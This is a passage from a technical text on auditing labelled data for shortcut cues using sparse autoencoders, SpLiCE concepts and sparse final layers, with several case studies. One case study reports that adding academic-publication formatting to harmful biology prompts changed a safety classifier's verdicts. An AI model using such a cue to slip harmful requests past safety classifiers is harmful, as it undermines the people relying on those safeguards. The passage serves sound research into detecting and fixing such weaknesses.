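Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from public records and the web, most of them more recent than anything in RVL-CDIP and many of them never printed on paper. They kept only clear examples and found enough for 12 of the 16 categories. The seven image classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP were 21.6 to 27.9 points less accurate on these pages than on the original test set. Four image–text models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP were 36 to 41 points more accurate on the new pages, which were therefore not inherently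 harder.

A drop like this shows that something is wrong, but not what. Training on the corrected labels raised accuracy on the new pages by 10.0 to 15.7 points. Training without the stamped codes, a plausible cause because the new pages have none, changed it by between −3.4 and +0.2 points. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's improvement, from 83.7 to 97.2%, came from handwritten pages, most of which it had been misclassifying. On the original test set, with its labels also corrected, LayoutLMv3 gained only 2.7 points.

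## Choosing a set of interpretable features

To name the cause of a defect, an auditor has to describe every example using features that a person can read. The choice of features limits what the audit can find. For example, if no feature detects a final full stop, the audit will miss the full-stop shortcut, however well it predicts the label. For text, the main options are simple counts and the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For images, they are a vocabulary of named concepts and a small selection of a trained network's own features.

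### Counts and columns

Word counts, text lengths and table columns take almost no computation, and their values are exact. An auditor rarely has to guess what they mean, although a column heading can mislead. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero stood for "normal". Counts are also enough to find many shortcuts. In the human and ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, an auditor can find the full-stop problem by counting how often each token comes last, without a neural network.

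Word counts miss properties that have no fixed wording. A sarcastic review and a sincere one may contain the same words, and a text can be formal or evasive in many ways. Topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, pick up subject matter but don't use word order. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) recommends sparse autoencoders instead, because their features come from a language model's activations, which reflect the context in which each word appears.

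### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector x that the reader model computes for one token and turns it into a much longer vector a. It then tries to rebuild x from a:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is a latent, and column j of W_dec is the direction that latent j contributes to the reconstruction. For Gemma-2-9B, x has 3,584 entries, and one widely used SAE has 16,384 latents. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

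‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ a_j

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and none of them would need to match a single concept. The penalty usually keeps fewer than 1% of the latents active at once. Some newer designs enforce sparsity by a rule, such as keeping only the k largest activations (TopK SAEs) or applying a separate learned threshold to each latent (JumpReLU SAEs).

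The main argument for SAEs is that training them requires neither labels nor a list of concepts, so they may have latents for cues no auditor would have thought of. Auditors seldom need to train their own, because research groups have published SAEs for several open models. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model, with a published SAE of 65,536 latents.

### Writing the descriptions

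Training produces numbered latents without names. To describe a latent, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, and ask what the activating phrases have in common. The non-activating phrases help rule out descriptions broad enough to fit any text.

Another language model can then score the description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores of this kind and a third based on embeddings. For the detection score, the scoring model uses only the description to sort phrases into activating and non-activating ones. The fuzz score measures whether the model can tell correctly marked words from randomly marked ones within activating phrases. The embedding score measures whether the description's embedding is closer to those of activating phrases than to those of non-activating ones. On all three, a score of 0.5 is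 no better than guessing.

### From tokens to texts

An SAE produces one vector per token, but labels usually apply to whole texts. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly kept only the latents at the last token, where the reader model has processed everything that came before. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens:

v_j = max a_j(t), over the tokens t of the text

They often reduce this to a yes or no, depending on whether the latent was active anywhere.

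Taking each latent's maximum activation across the text can hide a shortcut that reading only the last token reveals, and vice versa. If texts in only one class end with a full stop, the last token shows the difference. The maximum hides it when texts have more than one sentence, because almost all of them contain a full stop somewhere, so a full-stop latent is active in both classes. An emoji in the middle of a message may not affect the activations at the last token, but the maximum picks it up wherever it occurs.

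Taking the maximum also makes long texts seem to contain more of every concept. A latent that fires by chance on one token in a thousand will be active somewhere in about 10% of texts of 100 tokens and 63% of texts of 1,000 tokens. If one class has longer texts, hundreds of latents will seem to predict that class. An auditor can avoid this by comparing texts of similar length.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes little sense for raw activations, whose individual dimensions have no meaning of their own. For a dense probe, Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling, a weighted average over tokens in which the probe learns the weights. A fair comparison between SAE latents and dense probes has to include dense probes with attention pooling.

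### Named concepts for images

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes an image as a short list of weighted words. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to map images and text to vectors in the same space, with each image close to its caption. If an image's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors for "beach", "dog" and "sunset", those words describe the image.

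Let z be the image's vector and C a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary. SpLiCE looks for the smallest number of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as z:

minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. Solving this exactly would mean searching through a huge number of word combinations, so in practice SpLiCE solves an easier problem with a similar solution:

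minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0

The second term is the sum of the weights, which plays the same role as the sparsity penalty in an SAE. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, most images have 5 to 20 active concepts.

The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. Bhalla and colleagues dropped near-synonyms, as well as phrases whose vector is almost the average of the vectors for their two words. They require weights to be non-negative because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite that a negative weight could describe. When they allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the active concepts matched human captions less well.

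CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so no positive sum of word vectors can reproduce an image vector well. Before fitting such a sum, SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescales each result to length one.

The method also assumes that CLIP represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures on one blank canvas and approximated the canvas's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mix. The cosine similarity between this sum and the canvas's true vector was 0.76, so the assumption holds only approximately.

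SpLiCE needs no training or labels, and every feature is named from the start. Bhalla and colleagues show that it also finds concepts other than objects, such as "macro shot", "blackandwhite bw" and the words on a street sign. This suggests that the method could also detect a cue like the source tags on the horse photographs. In CIFAR-100, it linked the class "woman" to swimwear.

### A sparse final layer

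Many image networks end in a linear layer that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features from the layers before it. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network, there are 2,048 of these features, and nearly all of them have some weight for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the trained features and replace only the last layer with one that uses few of them. For a numerical target y, the objective is

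minimise (1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[(1 − α)/2 · ‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

X contains the features of the N examples, and β contains the weights. The ‖β‖₁ term pushes most weights to exactly zero, while the ‖β‖² term stabilises the choice among features with similar information. For class labels, a classification loss replaces the squared error. Wong and colleagues fit the layer for a series of values of λ, then take the sparsest version whose accuracy is within 5% of the best.

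On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier. Reading the largest weights of an ordinary final layer is not a substitute, as the following accuracies show.

| Final layer | All features | Ten largest weights per class only | Without those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

The ordinary layer still gets more than half of the images right without its ten most important features, so someone who inspects only those ten learns little about what else it uses. The sparse layer's ten most important features account for nearly all of its accuracy. The effect of using the sparse layer on accuracy varies between datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points here and by 5.9 points on a set of ten kinds of scene, but rose by 4.4 points for a classifier of insulting comments.

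Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the selected features. Annotators saw visualisations of five features for an unnamed class and guessed which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer's features and 36% of the time with the ordinary layer's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

An auditor can run a suspect dataset through a network that somebody else trained and fit the sparse layer to the suspect labels. This can reveal visual cues that no short phrase describes, such as a texture. But the features have no names, so a person has to work out what they mean from the images that activate them most or from synthetic images optimised to activate them. The synthetic images are often hard to interpret. For their published examples, Wong and colleagues used networks trained to withstand small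 adversarial changes to the input, whose features tend to look more natural to people.

### Wrong descriptions

In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a single latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but a language model had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent evidently responded to Italian things. The description left this out, perhaps because many of the phrases given to the model contained Italian surnames.

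An auditor who trusted the incorrect description would report a bizarre shortcut. A latent with an incorrect description may predict the label well even though its description has nothing to do with the task, but so may a latent that reveals a genuine shortcut. The full-stop latent, for instance, has a correct description that is unrelated to authorship. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to read the examples in the audited dataset on which the latent is active. Jiang and colleagues write new descriptions for the 200 latents that differ most between the datasets they compare, which takes much less work than correcting tens of thousands.

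Better descriptions cannot make every latent interpretable. In the *DECODE* study, three interpretability researchers each assessed all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, using three independently written descriptions per latent. They judged 45 to 51% of the latents well explained and 43 to 46% noisy, meaning that the activating phrases had no recognisable pattern. Only 5 to 9% had a clear pattern that the descriptions missed.

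These percentages are rough, because each researcher judged only about a hundred latents by hand and a small classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents, using a score averaged over the categories, with a maximum of 1. The researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. All three researchers nevertheless found noise to be the most common fault by far. Automatic scores are a poor way to detect it, since a rule based on them alone classed 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set as well explained. Disagreement among several descriptions of the same latent is a better warning sign.

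### Latents that miss cases

A description can also be accurate but incomplete. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" did this with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC was 0.64. Removing all but the most relevant latent from their eight-latent probe raised the probe's AUC on the French text by only 0.024, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. An auditor can test for this problem by translating or paraphrasing the text and checking whether the score drops sharply.

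Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used this kind of test to measure a latent's sensitivity. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate the latent, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and defined sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activated it. In a family of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of Gemma-2-9B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million.

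Some latents do badly despite the high averages. In one of the SAEs with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poorly generated passages don't explain these failures. Human judges saw 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from real activating text, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it. The true averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

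Low sensitivity makes a shortcut look weaker than it is. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUC is 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2, where p₁ and p₀ are the proportions of texts in the two classes that have the feature. The full stop in the earlier example ends 90% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, so its AUC is 0.75. A latent that detects only one in five of these full stops would be active on 18% of AI texts and 8% of human texts. Its AUC would be only 0.55, which an auditor could easily overlook.

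### Absorption

The sparsity penalty is one cause of missed cases. Suppose every algebra text is also a mathematics text, and let w₁ and w₂ be the directions for mathematics and algebra in the reader model's activations. With one latent for each concept, an algebra text activates both at strength 1 and incurs a penalty of 2. Training can reduce this penalty by moving part of the mathematics direction into the algebra latent. If the algebra latent contributes w₂ + δw₁, the mathematics latent can activate at only 1 − δ on algebra texts, and the sum is still w₁ + w₂.

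*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the resulting average penalty as

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. If 10% of the inputs are algebra and 30% are other mathematics, the penalty falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.4 at δ = 1. At that point, the mathematics latent is silent on all algebra texts. This is absorption, and the reconstruction error gives no sign of it because the reconstruction has not changed.

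Absorption can produce a false finding as well as hide a real one. For example, 40% of the texts in each of two classes might be about mathematics, with all of those in class A about algebra and none of those in class B. If absorption keeps the mathematics latent from activating on algebra, the latent will be active on 0% of class A and 40% of class B. An auditor who relies on its description would wrongly conclude that class B contains more mathematics. The error is visible only in texts where the latent is inactive, so the auditor has to read some of those too.

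Researchers measure absorption using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct answer is always known. They train a linear probe to find the direction for a letter, select the latents that best detect that letter, and count how often those latents fail on words that begin with it (*Tree SAE*, 2026). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. In *C²R* (2026), an SAE on Gemma-2-2B had a rate of 0.199, and adding a training penalty lowered it to 0.059 without worsening reconstruction. Latents for rare letters were no more prone to absorption than others. These rates may not hold for the concepts that matter in an audit, since tone and topic don't divide words as neatly as first letters do.

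### Split concepts

A wide SAE may also divide one concept among several latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which a latent splits into several that share its direction but are active on different inputs. The similarity between the original latent's activations and those of one part is √(mᵢ/m), where mᵢ/m is that part's share of the original's total squared activation. If a latent splits into four equal parts, each has a similarity of only 0.5 to the original.

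When a cue is split across several latents, each latent can be much more weakly associated with the label than the cue itself. If a cue occurs in every positive example and no negative one, a single latent for it would have an AUC of 1. If four latents each cover a different quarter of those positive examples, each has an AUC of 0.625. A split cue appears as a group of latents with similar descriptions and directions, all weakly associated with the same label. Counting the cue as present when any of these latents is active restores the full association.

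Sometimes the division follows no meaningful boundary. In the *DECODE* study, one latent was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each latent's description was accurate, and the researcher noticed the gap only by comparing the two latents. The three researchers put 18 to 57 latents in this category. That is probably an undercount, because they recovered only 23 to 44% of such latents in the reference set.

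### Missing concepts

A fixed vocabulary can leave out concepts that appear in the data. SpLiCE's list of common words and phrases lacks the names of many animal classes in ImageNet, such as "red-breasted merganser". Bhalla and colleagues found that adding the class names made classification from SpLiCE's concepts markedly more accurate. SAEs can also have deliberate gaps. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 latents, probably because the company that published it had removed many for harmful content. If so, the gaps include latents that an auditor would need to find toxic text.

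Researchers disagree about how much information SpLiCE's vocabulary loses. Its reconstructions are often no closer to the original CLIP vectors than those from a random vocabulary, yet they classify images almost as well as the originals. On a set of celebrity portraits, for example, accuracy fell only from 98 to 97% for gender and from 91 to 88% for glasses. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that most of the lost information is unrelated to meaning, and the portrait results support this for everyday subjects. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, attribute reconstruction errors to a mismatch between the fixed vocabulary and the concepts that the data actually contains. The results on bird and dog breeds support their explanation for specialised subjects.

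Zhao and colleagues learn the concepts from the images instead. They find the main directions of variation in the CLIP vectors, then rotate these directions so that each image has a large value on a few of them and values near zero on the rest. They name each direction afterwards, using the images or text descriptions that score highest on it. This preserves more of the original information, but the descriptions may again be wrong.

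If a dense probe on the same vectors predicts the label much better than all the interpretable features together, the feature set is probably missing something that separates the classes. The missing feature could be a shortcut or a legitimate property of the task, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

### Differences between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can contain different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

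The unstable latents mostly respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. This matters for audits because many shortcuts are also surface patterns, so whether an SAE has a latent for one may depend on its random starting values. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the most stable latents of many runs. These SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, but an auditor looking for shortcuts should use them with caution because they may lack the latents that respond to formatting.

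Instability does not invalidate a finding, because the auditor can check it without the latent. For example, if a latent points to a final full stop, the auditor can count final full stops directly. Finding nothing is less informative, because another SAE might have had the right latent.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned reproducible latents. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

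Both studies compare the weights of latents rather than the texts that activate them. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, and that two latents with unrelated directions can be active on exactly the same inputs. For an audit, it is more useful to check whether latents from two SAEs activate on the same examples in the dataset.

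### Matching features to the suspicion

Wider SAEs offer more specific concepts but have lower sensitivity and more absorption. Tian and colleagues found that, at a given width, SAEs that allow more latents to be active at once have higher sensitivity. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these SAEs also gave better probes, while width made little difference to probe quality. A moderately wide SAE with many active latents is therefore a reasonable default. Counts should come first even when an SAE is available, because they take minutes to compute and cover the surface patterns that SAEs represent least consistently.

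| Data | Suspected defect | Features to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | A misleading or wrongly coded column | The columns themselves |
| Text | Punctuation, length or stock phrases that predict the label | Counts on the raw text, punctuation included |
| Text | Tone, topic or style that predicts the label | SAE latents, maximum over tokens |
| Text | Labels that conflict with a property of the whole text, such as grammar | SAE latents at the last token |
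| Photographs | Everyday objects, backgrounds or photographic styles that predict the label | SpLiCE concepts |
| Photographs | Cues without a common name, or specialised subjects | A sparse final layer, or concepts learned from the images |

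## Finding shortcut correlations in labelled data

Once every example has readable features, an auditor can rank thousands of features by how well they predict the label and study only the top few. The ranking is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to work out what each top feature responds to and whether it is relevant to the task.

### From class means to a suspect cue

The auditor first runs the dataset through the reader model and its SAE, and stores one value per latent for each text, either from the last token or as the maximum over all tokens. The next step compares the two classes. If z_ij is the value of latent j on example i, and the classes contain n₁ and n₀ examples, the difference in means is

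d_j = |(1/n₁) Σ z_ij − (1/n₀) Σ z_ij|

where the first sum runs over class 1 and the second over class 0. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the latents with the largest differences, 16 of them for a probe that people could easily read and 128 for a more accurate one. The formula works equally well for word counts, table columns and SpLiCE's concept weights.

Because d_j uses raw activations, it is biased towards latents with large values. Suppose one latent perfectly detects the final full stop from the earlier example, so it is active at strength 1 on 90% of AI-written texts and 40% of human texts. Its d_j is 0.5. Another latent is active at strength 30 on 12% of the AI texts and 10% of the human ones, which gives a d_j of 0.6. The second latent ranks higher, although its AUC is only 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the full-stop latent. An auditor can avoid this by recording only whether each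 latent is active, or by dividing each latent's values by their standard deviation.

Many of the selected latents will overlap, so the auditor next fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, as in the sparse final layer, and leaves a short list. If two latents respond to the same full stops, the regression may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. A dropped latent can therefore still point to a shortcut, so the top of the original list is worth reading as well as the top of the short one. The sign of a weight can also be misleading, because a latent's weight may mainly correct for another latent. The class means show directly which class activates a latent more.

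For each top-ranked latent, the auditor reads the description, then the examples from both classes that activate it most, with the activating tokens marked. If a competent person applying the labelling rule would not use the property these examples share, the auditor looks for the simplest property of the raw data that would explain the pattern, such as a character, a length or a source, and counts how often it occurs in each class.

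### Searching for readable predictors of a label

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) automates most of this procedure. Its method, HypotheSAEs, is meant for social scientists who want to know, for example, which properties of a headline attract clicks. An auditor can use the same output and judge whether each property should predict the label.

The method starts from text embeddings, which represent each text as a single vector (here of 1,536 numbers), so there are no tokens to combine. It trains a small SAE on the dataset's own embeddings, then fits an L1-penalised regression of the label on all the latents. It adjusts the penalty strength by binary search until the number of latents with non-zero weights equals the number of hypotheses the user wants. For each of these latents, a language model reads ten texts with high activation and ten with low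 activation and names a concept that separates them, repeating this several times. A second model then checks whether 200 further texts contain each proposed concept, and the method keeps the concept that best matches the latent.

The last step matters because the user ends up with a description, and a description can predict the label less well than the latent behind it. Movva and colleagues derive a limit on this loss. They define the separation score of a feature Z as

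S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference in the label's frequency between texts with the feature and texts without it. In the full-stop example, 69% of the texts with a final full stop are AI-written and 14% of those without one, so S is 0.55. If Ẑ records whether a text fits the description, then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

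provided that the feature and the concept each occur in fewer than half of the texts. Suppose a latent is active in 10% of texts and has a separation score of 0.50, and its description matches it with a precision and recall of 0.9. The limit is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the description itself has a score of at least 0.39. If either precision or recall is only 0.5, the limit is at least 0.5 and guarantees nothing.

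Movva and colleagues tested the method on online headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. The other 15 were not, so a feature can pass selection and still fail to hold up. Many of the significant hypotheses would not concern an auditor. For example, mentions of food safety predict a low restaurant rating, as they should. The method also probably suits cues of topic and tone better than cues of punctuation, since embedding models are mainly used to compare the meanings of texts.

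*Position*, a later paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Shortcut audits fit this distinction well. The SAE is useful until the cue is known, after which a line of code or direct annotation of the texts can usually replace the SAE.

A ranking over the whole dataset can miss a cue that is associated with opposite labels in different parts of it. Suppose half of the texts come from a forum, where 60% of AI-written posts and 20% of human posts contain an emoji, and the other half from newsletters, where the figures are reversed. Overall, 40% of the texts in each class contain an emoji, so the difference in means is zero. A classifier that can recognise the source could still use the cue. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs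 to select features conditional on variables that the researcher names, such as the source. Without the extension, an auditor can get much of the benefit by repeating the ranking within each source.

### How human and AI-written texts end

Kantamneni and colleagues found the clearest example of a text shortcut while examining the single best latent for each of their 113 datasets. One dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.82 and, on the examples, was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The automatic description of the latent as responding to statistical or numerical data was wrong.

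Punctuation isn't part of the texts' content, so the researchers suspected a shortcut. Their probes used only the last token of each text, so they counted the last tokens in each class. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. The final spaces may well come from how the human texts were collected or cleaned. If so, a classifier that uses them has learned about the dataset's preparation rather than writing style.

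They then found the same cue without an SAE. A dense probe can score any activation vector, including ones from texts outside the dataset. The researchers ran theirs on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and averaged the scores for each distinct token. Most of the tokens with the highest averages were punctuation, such as a full stop next to a closing quotation mark. The top ten also included the marker that opens every text and the letter Q, so the list needed some interpretation. A dense probe also produces a single list for everything it has learned. If it combined a punctuation cue with three others, the tokens for all four would be mixed together, whereas an SAE probe would probably list the cues as separate latents.

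### Numbers in headlines and the length of news items

Another dataset labels headlines by whether they date from Barack Obama's presidency. The best latent, described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", reached an AUC of 0.782. For Donald Trump's presidency, a latent described as numerical dates and percentages reached 0.812. Kantamneni and colleagues class both as potentially spurious.

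These two findings are weaker than the one about full stops. The latents' descriptions came from the same automatic procedure that had mistaken a punctuation latent for one about numerical data, so these latents may not respond to numbers either. If they do, whether they reveal a shortcut depends on which numbers they respond to. A year in a headline is good evidence of when it was written, and a model for dating headlines should use it. Article codes or timestamps that a website added only in some years would be a shortcut. An auditor could settle most of this by extracting every digit string from the headlines and tabulating them by period.

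A third case shows why the auditor should always include text length among the features. In three datasets of news items sorted by topic, the same latent predicted the label best, with AUCs between 0.988 and 0.991. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation. A single property of the content is unlikely to identify three different topics so well, and the latent also had a perfect AUC on another task where the label marked short texts. The researchers concluded that it was separating the news items by length, which a word count would have shown immediately.

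### Academic formatting in a classifier of harmful prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones, using mostly synthetic examples. They trained one classifier on SAE latents with an L1 penalty and read the examples that activated the latents with the largest weights. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on requests for the formatting of an academic publication, although the format of a requested answer is weak evidence of whether the request is dangerous.

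The latent was active in 10 to 15% of the examples in three of the synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real correlation in its training data. When the team removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets, but not on two of them, and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. Removing any useful feature, legitimate or not, would be expected to lower performance. The result on human-written prompts is more informative because it suggests that the latent helped only where the synthetic data contained the cue. Adding the cue to harmful prompts changed the verdicts of both this classifier and one trained on raw activations.

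Bricken and colleagues present these results as preliminary, but the results illustrate a problem that is likely to be common in synthetic data, where a language model writes each class's examples from different instructions and can give each class its own style. The team also noticed that classifiers using the maximum over all tokens did best on the synthetic datasets, while classifiers using only the last token did best on the human prompts. One explanation they consider is that taking the maximum makes about a hundred times as many latents active per prompt, which gives the classifier more accidental patterns to learn.

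### Peer reviews that are too easy to classify

Suspiciously high accuracy can be a reason to start an audit. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 106,413 human reviews of machine learning papers and matching AI-written reviews. Every detector was almost perfect, including a simple one based on counts of punctuation, parts of speech and similar features, which did much worse on more varied texts.

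To find out why, the researchers trained SAEs on a detector's activations, discarded latents with unreliable descriptions, and fitted an L1-penalised classifier to the rest. They ranked the latents by how much the classifier's score changed when they set each one to zero. The table shows some of the highest-ranked latents and the number of reviews in which each was active.

| Description of the latent | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
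|---|---|---|
| Double colons after a bold section header | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Peer-review feedback or decisions | 229 | 96,612 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |

The first two rows look like another case of the full-stop problem. If the bold headers came from the language model's instructions, different instructions would remove them, and the detector would lose one of its best cues. "Thorough" and "seems" are closer to what people mean by writing style, although they too may be specific to certain models or to peer review.

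The description in the fourth row must be too broad. All of the texts are peer reviews, so a latent that responded to peer-review feedback in general would be active in nearly all the human ones too. Dugan and colleagues found that this fault is common. In an informal check, they had language models turn descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their latents almost perfectly, while the others matched more text than the latent did. Comparing a description with the class counts is a quick way to notice when it is too broad.

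It is harder to say which of these cues are spurious than it was for the human and ChatGPT texts. Dugan and colleagues argue that if AI-written text shows a formatting quirk consistently across contexts, a detector has good reason to use it. They leave whoever runs the detector to decide about each feature. The labels record only whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so any habit of the machine is evidence that a machine wrote it. For such tasks, it helps to check whether a cue still predicts the label when the topic, prompt or model changes, which an auditor can test on data from another source.

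In a second experiment, the same team tried to detect AI text in a dataset covering many domains and 41 language models. They built classifiers on the latents of an ordinary language model that hadn't been trained for this task. Many of the top latents responded to things like HTML attributes and software licences, which look like traces of where the texts came from. Yet on the official test set, which contains different kinds of text, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.856 for a neural detector. When the researchers kept only the latents with reliable descriptions, the AUC was 0.882. A classifier can evidently use both latents that look like shortcuts and latents that carry over to new data, and reading the top of the list doesn't show how much each kind contributes to its accuracy.

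### Swimwear, purple flowers and chain-link fences

For photographs, the same procedure can start from SpLiCE's named concepts. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the concept weights over each class of CIFAR-100. Two of the ten strongest concepts for "woman" were "swimwear" and "bra". For "man", the only clothing among the top 50 concepts was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women who were partially undressed or wearing bikinis or underwear.

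This shortcut would be easy to miss in a ranking by predictive power. If 70 of 600 women and no men wear swimwear, the cue has an AUC of only 0.56, because most of the images don't contain it. It could still affect every photograph that does, and a model that associates women with swimwear may do more harm than the effect on accuracy suggests. An auditor concerned about stereotypes should therefore read further down the list for classes of people, and consider how one-sided a concept is as well as how common it is.

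In ImageNet, SpLiCE linked monarch butterflies to lilac flowers, and nearly half of the monarchs in the validation set appear with purple flowers. The correlation may have little to do with careless collection, since butterflies visit flowers in nature. But a classifier that relies on the flowers could still fail on a monarch resting on bark.

When features have no names, people have to supply them. Wong and colleagues used online annotators to describe the features in their sparse final layer. For each feature, an annotator saw three strongly activating photographs from each of two classes, described any visual pattern the photographs shared, and marked for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Using two classes helped to isolate the pattern, because photographs of a single class have a lot in common, most of it unrelated to the feature.

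Annotators could identify a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for an ordinary one, and they judged a smaller fraction of its patterns to be in the surroundings rather than the object. The patterns in the surroundings included chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Untrained people can easily distinguish an object from its surroundings, but this only approximates the distinction between task features and shortcuts. For example, an annotator could reasonably count swimwear as part of the object because the person in the photograph is wearing it, even if it is a shortcut.

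Wong and colleagues also applied the sparse layer to two classifiers of toxic comments. In the first, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words associated with the features for "toxic". Other researchers had already tried to remove this bias from the second classifier. Such words no longer counted towards "toxic" in that classifier, but they made up 43% of the words associated with the features for "non-toxic", and adding one to a toxic comment often changed the prediction to "non-toxic". An auditor who checked only the features for "toxic" would have concluded that the bias had been removed.

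### Grouping and captioning a classifier's evidence

A difference in means shows what a classifier could learn from the data. Some recent methods instead examine a trained classifier and summarize the evidence behind many of its decisions as a few patterns that a person can inspect. For text, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for exploring how SAE latents relate to a classifier's predictions and errors.

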